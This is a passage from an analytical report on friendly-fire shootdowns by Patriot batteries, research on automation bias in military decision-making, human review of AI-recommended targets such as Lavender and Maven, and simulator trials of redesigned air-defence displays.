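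A minute would have been enough for a radio call, but according to the inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people near it.

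*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder and a return route that planners had written without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The RAF's list is more useful because transponders will fail in any war, and the other factors determined what happened when this one did.

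### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, while the computers could stay in automatic mode. In practice, this gave an order to ready a launcher the same effect as an order to fire, although it seemed to restore human approval because no missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready.

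In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, a false track that he attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement and, Hawley writes, either did not know or did not remember that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, its seeker searched for a target and found the F/A-18, and the interceptor steered into it. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, died.

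Researchers call this a mode error, in which a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The tactical director had formal control throughout and could have kept the launchers on standby, but did not know what the order would do.

Official accounts differ from Hawley's 2017 version, in which the track's symbol represented no real object. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, and that the public summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report had also called the F/A-18 misclassified, so his description changed.

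The later version is more convincing in one respect, because it explains how a jet heading for its carrier could appear as a ballistic missile. It also suggests that an IFF query might not have helped the crew. A real aircraft might have replied, but a query aimed at a false track would probably have gone unanswered, as it would with a missile.

### Why two reports may be worth little more than one

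When two batteries and the battalion's command post all report a missile, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Neighbouring radars can suffer the same interference, and the batteries run the same classification software. The command post has no radar, so its display may only repeat a battery's conclusion. Public accounts do not establish which of these factors produced the agreement on 2 April.

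A calculation shows the size of the effect. Let A be a report of a missile from the first battery and B a report from the second. Then

odds after both = odds before × [P(A | missile) / P(A | friendly)] × [P(B | A, missile) / P(B | A, friendly)]

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, which it rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. This ratio can serve as the odds, 1 to 4,000, that a new track is a missile. If a battery reports "missile" for 99 per cent of real missiles and for only 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000, one such report raises the odds to about 1 to 4, which is only a 20 per cent chance that the track is a real missile.

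If the second battery's errors are independent of the first's, its report raises the chance from 20 per cent to more than 99 per cent. But suppose that when the first battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the second does too nine times out of ten. The last factor in the formula is then 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, and the second report raises the chance only to 21 per cent.

The error rates are invented, and the starting odds are an average for the whole war. A crew that has just been warned of a launch should start with much higher odds of a missile. The ratio also leaves out six Iraqi missiles that, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews did not fire at because of where they would land. Counting those gives about 2,700 flights for each missile, which does not change the point. The same reasoning applies to false tracks, with "nothing there"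 in place of "friendly", although nobody has published how often false tracks appeared.

A second report is useful if it comes from a sensor with different weaknesses, such as the radar on an aircraft or an Aegis ship. The board found that these systems did not routinely exchange and match their tracks with Patriot's.

### What the reviews found

The number of flights made some mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board notes that with 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, there were millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three misidentified aircraft. The actual number of observations is uncertain, but a system that is right almost every time can still shoot down friendly aircraft if it makes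 enough observations.

The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence units had no shared picture, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The procedures were largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software.

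Yet the board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and those missiles caused no coalition damage or deaths. The board asked for more operator oversight and control, which would need new software, displays and training. It also asked for safe corridors for returning aircraft, but it did not recommend removing the automation.

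In the best-known statistic on the shootdowns, Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A pilot's risk on any one flight was far smaller, at about 1 in 20,500 (two losses in 41,000 flights). The Army had good reason to call the result unacceptable, but 11 engagements are too few to predict the rate in another war. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

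Vane asked Hawley's team to explain how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. The team's explanation starts with "undisciplined automation", which means automating functions without due regard for the effects on the people who remain. Patriot's designers expected operators to do whatever the computer couldn't. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

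Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct the problem in later upgrades, and information about it did not reach crew training. Nobody tested the general assumption that operators would make up for the errors. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what their training and the Army had taught them.

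Hawley had warned the Army about automation in air defence in a 1992 paper and regarded the shootdowns as incidents waiting to happen, so he was not a neutral observer. He also quotes from classified inquiry reports that outsiders can't check. But the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board separately found that crews had learned to trust the system, so that part of his case has independent support. The benefit of better training is less certain, because a more sceptical crew on 22 March would still have faced a silent aircraft, a symbol based on loose criteria and a missing data link.

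Later testing gives some reason to doubt the remedies. In 2006 the Army tried new software and a larger command post, similar in concept to an Aegis ship's combat information center, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. Hawley reports that friendly-fire shots and the conditions that cause them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The unit's training had gone badly, however, so the results do not show what a well-prepared crew could do with the equipment.

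By 2017, instructors were teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley says the Army had not made the courses much longer. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force took over the authority to fire. Requiring permission protects aircraft, but missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask for it, and Hawley writes that the change took Patriot "out of the fight". The Iraqis fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so it is unknown whether the restriction would have let any through.

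### Army and Navy practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace the shootdowns to the Army's habits. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they argue that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer similar automatic functions but that the two services use them differently.

Kahn and colleagues describe an Army bias towards the system, citing guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default, as well as the criticism of rote drills. They describe a Navy bias towards the human. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to an air engagement, and they can identify tracks by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the IFF equipment may be working badly and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a silent contact.

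They cite the Vincennes as a failure of the Navy's approach. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They conclude that organisations can shape how much people trust a machine, but that both approaches carry risks.

It is plausible that the services differ in who makes the decision, but the evidence is uneven. The same Navy manual says that if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." That rule leaves the decision with a person, but it gives a silent friendly aircraft no more protection than Patriot's criteria gave the Tornado. The difference between the services may also come partly from their missions rather than their cultures, because Patriot crews in Iraq were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgment than most aircraft do.

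CSET published the report in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shootdown. The incident supports part of the report's argument, because people, not the computer, decided that the tracks were missiles. But the crew trusted a failing IFF system, which weakens the suggestion that Navy crews are more sceptical of their equipment. Although one ship can't show how the whole Navy behaves, the incident shows that leaving the decision to people does not ensure that they question the data they base it on.

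## Automation bias and computer-recommended targets

The crew of Gettysburg made a wrong identification from what the displays showed. Some newer decision-support systems also recommend an identity, a target or an action, and leave the decision to a human. The value of that decision depends on how people treat a computer's advice.

### When reliance becomes a bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other information. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who did much of the early work on it, described automation in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A case counts as automation bias only if conflicting information was available and the person ignored or discounted it.

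Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong cue, which is an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert, which is an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission. Their example of omission is a driver who was watching a film in 2016 when his Tesla's software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The Tornado shootdown is a weak case of automation bias, strictly defined, because the Patriot crew had so little other information to check.

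Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them and some without. The gauges were always right. When the computer failed to prompt a needed action, students who had the computer missed the action 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer prompted an action that was wrong according to the gauges, students followed the prompt about 65 per cent of the time.

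Following a machine and turning out to be wrong is not enough to show bias, since even a very good machine sometimes errs. Suppose there are two possible answers, the machine is right with probability p, the person alone is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree,

P(machine right) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

For p = 0.95 and q = 0.8, the machine is right in about 83 per cent of disagreements. A person who knows nothing else about the case should therefore defer to it, and will be wrong in about one disagreement in six despite reasoning correctly. The answer changes if the person has seen something specific that the machine didn't take into account, such as a known fault in the IFF.

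The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable. In the example, someone who always keeps their own answer is wrong 20 per cent of the time when they could have been wrong 5 per cent. An experiment therefore has to separate good advice from bad to show which error people make.

### Approval by consent and by exception

Patriot's semi-automatic mode uses management by consent, in which the computer acts only after a person approves. Its automatic mode uses management by exception, in which the computer acts unless a person stops it in time.

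Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, studied automation bias in the control of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight when a new target appears. The operator must quickly choose which of several missiles to divert, and each choice leaves that missile's original target uncovered. Cummings reported automation bias when the software recommended a single answer. She argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has given them a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse.

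In a later simulation, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested how many missiles one person could manage. Forty-two U.S. Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Their situation awareness and their performance on three measures fell significantly with 16 missiles. The experiment measured workload, not automation bias, but an operator with no time to check a recommendation can only accept it, refuse it or put off deciding.

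Requiring an operator's consent does not guarantee that the operator checks what the automation proposes. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter (2001) had 30 airline pilots fly simulated descents in which the automation could not act without their consent. Each flight contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic controller's instruction or between the instruction and what the automation proposed to do. The pilots often consented without noticing the conflict, especially when they were short of time.

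The main difference between management by consent and management by exception is that a recommendation nobody reviews leads to an attack only under exception. The main argument for exception is that waiting for approval may be deadlier than firing without it when a missile is 30 seconds from a ship. The argument is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, which can usually wait.

### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

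The largest experiment on AI advice in a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 civilian adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after participants had given their own, which they could then keep or change. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

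Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

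The curve mixes good and bad decisions, because the survey randomised whether the advice was right and counted every change of answer alike. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of automation bias. More usefully, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad, and the accuracy of their changes rose with that background from around 50 per cent to nearly 70.

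*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the analysis separated right advice from wrong and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but this description hardly affected the civilians.

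Military training may explain the gap, but this comparison can't show that it does. The civilians answered in 2022 and came from nine countries. They got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. The estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, but not for every difference between a West Point class and an international sample.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure may be unreliable. They write that they looked for trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they count 516 trials, nearly as many as would be expected to have AI advice of any kind. With 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, that number would be about 524. If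 the 516 include trials in which the AI agreed, some of the people scored as rejecting correct advice had simply been right from the start.

Kahn and colleagues' historical example of aversion is also doubtful. They write that when Vincennes shot down an airliner, Aegis had identified it correctly and the crew rejected the identification. But the crew assigned the identity themselves, and they disregarded altitude data, not a recommendation.

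Both surveys probably understate the bias that would develop in a working crew. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the adviser's, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first. Participants also lacked long experience with a machine that was nearly always right. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found in a 2016 research review that such experience makes errors from automation bias more common. Neither survey could detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

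### Decisions to shoot and to strike

An Australian experiment simulated a combat decision more closely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each. In each scene, a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot. Some scenes had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

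Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly, but what the stranger carried did affect their decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report of the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The team had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. With 81 people, the estimates are imprecise enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

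The result transfers poorly to a combat information centre. The gunners could see that a person was holding a camera when the label read "rifle", but an air-defence officer who doubts a red symbol can't look at the aircraft, so has to find other evidence to check the symbol.

The largest study with military participants is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a replica of a targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the software or human intelligence officers.

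*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information about the target removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming the bias without evidence, but warns against relying too heavily on one study.

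He is right that the assumption needed testing, but reviewers who distrust the software could reject more of its recommended targets and still approve most of the wrong ones. The detailed information that restored participants' trust would be an improvement only if it helped them tell good targets from bad. They also knew that nobody would die, and they did not have hundreds more recommendations waiting.

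### Lavender, Gospel and Maven

Israel's systems are the best-known case of computer-recommended targeting, and much of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officers. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, credits the Israeli magazine +972 with identifying it under its Hebrew name, Habsora. Another, Lavender, rates how likely a person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad.

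In April 2024, +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent of them correct and approved the system for wide use. Reviewers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man, since the armed groups have no female members. According to the officers, the people wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name.

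The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military has been more open about Gospel. In 2023, the military's website said that the system produces a recommendation for a human researcher, and that the goal was a complete match between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification. A high rate of agreement would be reassuring only if researchers identified targets independently, because those who copied the system's recommendations would also match them completely.

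Researchers still disagree about whether reviews of Lavender's recommendations lasted only 20 seconds. In a footnote to their cadet study, Kahn and colleagues judge the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. *Black Box Warfare* repeats the 20-second figure as one that reports suggested, in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The figure is compatible with Kahn and colleagues' explanation, because commanders who had decided to accept one wrong name in ten would have had little reason to require longer reviews.

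The U.S. military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images and other sensor data, uses computer vision to pick out possible targets, and passes them on for a decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues describe the same comparison as a hundredfold saving in time, but the figures show a saving in people.

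Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one of the corps's targeting officers thought he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The same article reported that the corps's human analysts recognised a tank with 84 per cent accuracy, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These accuracy figures are old for computer vision and are weak evidence of how accurate Maven is in 2026.

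In the war against Iran in 2026, U.S. Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively, and officers received in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. In March 2026 the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not say in that statement how long those people looked at each target or how often they rejected one.

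In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. They attribute the limited scrutiny of such software to a flawed assumption that people remain in charge of the decision.

### What a reviewer would have to catch

If the officers' accounts of Lavender are right, 10 per cent of its 37,000 recommendations were wrong, and reviewers would have had 3,700 errors to find. The table shows how their workload changes with the time spent on each recommendation, assuming eight-hour shifts without a break. The middle rows use the two speeds from the Maven officer's estimate.

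| Time per recommendation | Reviews in one shift | Errors among them | Shifts needed for all 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 144 | 26 |
| 45 seconds | 640 | 64 | 58 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 24 | 154 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | about 5 | 771 |

At 20 seconds per name, a reviewer would see a wrong name every 200 seconds on average. To cut errors among approved names from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch 131 of the 144 wrong names without rejecting any correct ones. At 10 minutes per name, 26 people could review the whole list in about a month. That is a modest number of people for an army at war, so a 20-second review would be a choice about staff and speed that the software did not force.

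Approval by exception could also let through names that no one had checked. If the reviewer got through only 80 per cent of the shift's 1,440 names before the time to object ran out, 288 would go forward unseen, and about 29 of those would be wrong.

Critics often say that human approval at this pace is a formality. The claim becomes testable if it means that the reviewer's decision does not depend on whether the recommendation is right. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects and f the share of correct ones rejected by mistake. The share of errors among approved targets is then

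e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If a reviewer rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, the share of errors among the approved targets is the same as before the review, however many targets the reviewer refused. If 10 per cent of the recommended names are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors and rejects 5 per cent of the correct names, about 5.5 per cent of the approved names are wrong. An army that wanted to show that its review works could insert recommendations that it knows to be wrong and publish how many the reviewers catch. An overall rejection rate would not be enough, because it does not separate rejected errors from rejected correct names.

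Even a genuine check can achieve very little. Suppose that one in 20 of the wrong names belongs to a woman. A reviewer who checks only the person's sex, and makes no mistakes, catches 7 of the 144 errors in a shift and lowers the share of wrong names from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. Spending longer on the same check would not help. Rereading the data that misled the software would help little, because the data could mislead the reviewer too, just as a second Patriot battery adds little when it shares the first one's errors.

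If Lavender's reviewers worked as the officers described, automation bias may be the wrong name for what happened. A reviewer ordered to check only one thing neglects other information because of the order, not out of misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues write more generally that senior commanders would be at fault for instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The effect of orders also limits how far *Black Box Warfare* can answer the critics, because soldiers may be wary of a computer's targets when a researcher asks for their judgment and still approve them quickly when ordered to work fast.

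The usual reply to these concerns is that people may do worse without the software. In August 2021, for example, American drone crews and analysts followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber, and killed him and nine other civilians. If unaided analysts misidentified 20 per cent of their targets, a machine that misidentified 10 per cent would halve the error rate even if the reviewer caught none of its mistakes. No published figures allow that comparison for Lavender, and in Maven's early results people identified tanks more accurately than the software did.

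A system with a lower error rate can also make more errors in total if it produces more targets. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. If the people were wrong about 20 per cent of their targets and the AI system about 5 per cent, the people would produce 20 wrong targets in a year and the system about 910. Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany see a danger even when every target is lawful, because armies have often held back for lack of targets. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army without such software would destroy less.

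In air defence, the enemy determines how many missiles arrive, so a machine with a lower error rate should make fewer wrong engagements. Software that searches for targets, however, also creates more opportunities for someone to make a mistake.

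## Display designs that have been tested with crews

A person checking a computer's conclusion needs evidence beyond that conclusion, and designers have tried to put more of that evidence on the screen. In the 1990s, two American projects tested redesigned displays in simulators, one with Navy officers and the other with Air Force controllers.

### Why the Navy built a new display

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) after two opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and the aircraft hit it with missiles. A year later USS Vincennes fired on an Iranian airliner. A display that only made crews quicker to shoot might have saved Stark, but it would not have protected the airliner.

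*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes how researchers first tested officers on existing displays. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention. The officers took only half of the actions that their rules of engagement required, and made an average of 14 errors serious enough to risk lives or political embarrassment. It is unclear whether that average is for one scenario or all four, though the breakdown of error types fits one scenario better.

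Many of the errors occurred because officers had too much to remember. The existing displays showed a track's current altitude as a number, with no history. To notice that track 7022 was diving, an officer had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract the current 10,000, often while following three or four other tracks. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and forgot which aircraft they had already warned. Some also kept their first assessment of a track after new information contradicted it.

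The designers also drew on an analysis of 183 decisions from 14 real incidents involving Aegis crews. In 103 of these decisions, officers were working out what was going on. About 87 per cent of the time, they did this by recognising a familiar pattern (feature matching). In the remaining cases, they constructed an explanation for facts that didn't fit together (story generation). A display therefore had to support quick recognition most of the time and slower reasoning when the evidence conflicted.

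### What the display showed

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a display divided into several panels. The designers wanted to make the ship's existing data more useful and leave the decisions to the officers.

One panel, the track profile, plots the selected track's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its path so far. An officer can see a descent on the plot without subtracting altitudes. The panel also draws the zones in which the aircraft could hit the ship and the ship could hit the aircraft. A summary panel gives the track's speed, IFF data and other details, with an arrow that shows whether it is climbing, level or descending. A third panel sets out the planned responses on a timeline and marks those the crew has already carried out. Alerts show how long ago something happened,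 so officers don't have to work it out from a clock time.

The panel for conflicting evidence, called the basis for assessment, lists the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, missing information, and the assumptions an officer must make to accept the assessment. The standard track symbol has no room for these details. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the officer may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down might prompt the officer to send a fighter to look.

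### How eight teams performed

Eight experienced teams each ran four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous tracks. They used only their existing displays in two scenarios and added the new display in the other two. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the new display 66 per cent of the time.

With the new display, teams named significantly more of the tracks that five independent experts considered critical. The advantage appeared early and midway through the scenarios but had disappeared by the end, when the dangerous tracks may have been obvious without it. Teams were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They also spent less time sharing basic sensor data with each other.

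The display did not change how often teams warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar. Morrison and colleagues suggest that commanders with a clearer picture may have felt able to hold off on these provocative steps. That is possible, but the result gives the explanation little support, because a fall in warnings would have fitted it even better.

The teams' conversations are better evidence that the display itself helped. Officers talked less to clarify the speeds, altitudes and IFF data that the new display showed, but just as much to find tracks on the map, which was not yet linked to the display. A general boost from trying something new would not explain this difference as well.

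Morrison and colleagues do not report the most important result, whether the display reduced wrongful engagements. Officers rated the basis-for-assessment panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but they looked more often at the panels for quick recognition. The trial was also small, with only eight teams, and at least some of its statistics appear to treat 16 comparisons from those teams as independent.

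The trial also cannot show which panel helped, because the researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately. They tested an earlier version of the display than the one they describe. The tested version included the track profile and the basis for assessment, but they do not say whether it had the altitude arrow. It also had a panel that compared each track with the profile of a known threat. The designers removed that panel because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

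The programme's last experiment was meant to combine the display with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999), in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. This design can show whether the combination works, but not how much of any effect comes from the display. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, mainly to refine the procedure. The training was worth testing because it let teams replay a scenario on the display, pause it at a difficult moment and discuss what they had missed.

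### The weapons directors' console

Weapons directors work aboard AWACS, an Air Force radar aircraft, and guide fighters towards enemy aircraft. Klinger, Andriole and colleagues (1993), in *Designing for Performance*, interviewed directors about difficult missions and redesigned their console in ten months for about $300,000. On the new display, red circles marked the most threatening enemy tracks, green circles marked the most valuable friendly ones, and colour separated land from water. The team also partly automated one procedure and added an on-screen menu so that directors looked away from the radar picture less often.

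Twenty-four directors took part in the trial. The researchers lost data from six to computer failures and excluded a seventh who seemed unwilling to learn the new system. This exclusion may have slightly favoured the new console. The remaining 17 had an average of 1,180 hours on the old console and only 4.5 hours of training on the new one. Each used both consoles, in separate three-and-a-half-hour simulations that escalated from peace to war.

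| Average per director | Old console | New console |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft shot down | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down by the enemy | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down by friendly forces | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Missiles that missed | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Enemy aircraft that entered friendly airspace | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Average depth reached by those aircraft (distance unit not given) | 56.0 | 39.3 |
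| Workload as directors rated it, out of 100 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Directors with the new console stopped intruders sooner, and a former instructor who did not know which console each director had used rated their performance about 25 per cent better. But the instructor worked from printed scores, so the rating largely summarises the other measures and adds little independent evidence.

The individual results are less certain than the overall improvement suggests. On most measures, Klinger and colleagues tested only for improvement, and they counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. With 28 measures, about three would pass that test by chance. Eight favoured the new console, more than chance would easily explain, but several of those measures overlap. The team also claims a 37 per cent faster reaction to visual alerts, but its own averages, 38.6 and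 37.2 seconds, differ by less than 4 per cent.

The trial provides no evidence that the new console prevented friendly fire. An average of 0.06 across 17 directors amounts to one friendly aircraft in total with each console. Friendly fire was too rare for a trial of this size to detect a difference, and almost any simulator test of a display meant to prevent it would have the same problem.

Directors performed better with the new console even though they found it more work. Klinger and colleagues plausibly attribute the extra workload to the short training, but only a longer trial could show whether it would fall with practice. An earlier pilot study had also shown the limits of asking users what they want. None of its three participants saw any value in the on-screen menu, but later users accepted it after the team improved it. The favourable ratings of the Navy's display deserve similar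 caution, because officers can like a panel that does not improve their decisions.

### Icons, uncertainty and changes

Klinger and colleagues had also wanted to replace the abstract symbols. Their preferred design put a small picture of the enemy aircraft inside a circle, surrounded by its heading, speed, altitude and track number. Arrows showed recent changes, and a click opened a graph of the last 60 seconds. The team did not have the time or money to build this, so the trial tested only the coloured circles. An early version drew several circles around each important track, but the team cut them to one because they were distracting.

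Harvey Smallman and colleagues reported in 2000 that people found realistic three-dimensional icons harder to identify than conventional military symbols. Many real aircraft look alike, especially when drawn at the size of a symbol, but designers can make abstract symbols clearly different from one another.

A picture can also suggest more knowledge than the sensors provide. A drawing of a particular fighter would show only the identity that the crew or software has assigned. If that identity is wrong, the drawing makes it look as if it came from a camera image. An abstract "unknown" symbol is less vivid but reflects more accurately what is known.

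Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz (2002) tested icons that became more degraded as the identity of a contact became less certain. People who had only the degraded icons judged whether contacts were friendly or hostile at least as well as people who also had numerical probabilities. This suggests that a display could show doubt about an identity without adding another number. But the probabilities in the experiment were correct. If software assigns a high probability to the wrong identity, the display will show a clear icon for that identity.

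Designers also have to decide how to alert operators to changes. In 2005, Mark St. John, Smallman and Daniel Manes interrupted people who were monitoring a simulated airspace, then gave them different tools for catching up. A list of the important changes worked better than a fast replay of what they had missed. People watching a replay still have to spot the changes themselves, so the Navy display's replay of a single selected track is probably more useful than a replay of the whole picture.

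A list or alert also takes time to read. If a display follows n tracks, each track produces r alerts a minute, and each alert takes s seconds to read, the share of an operator's time spent on alerts is

n × r × s / 60

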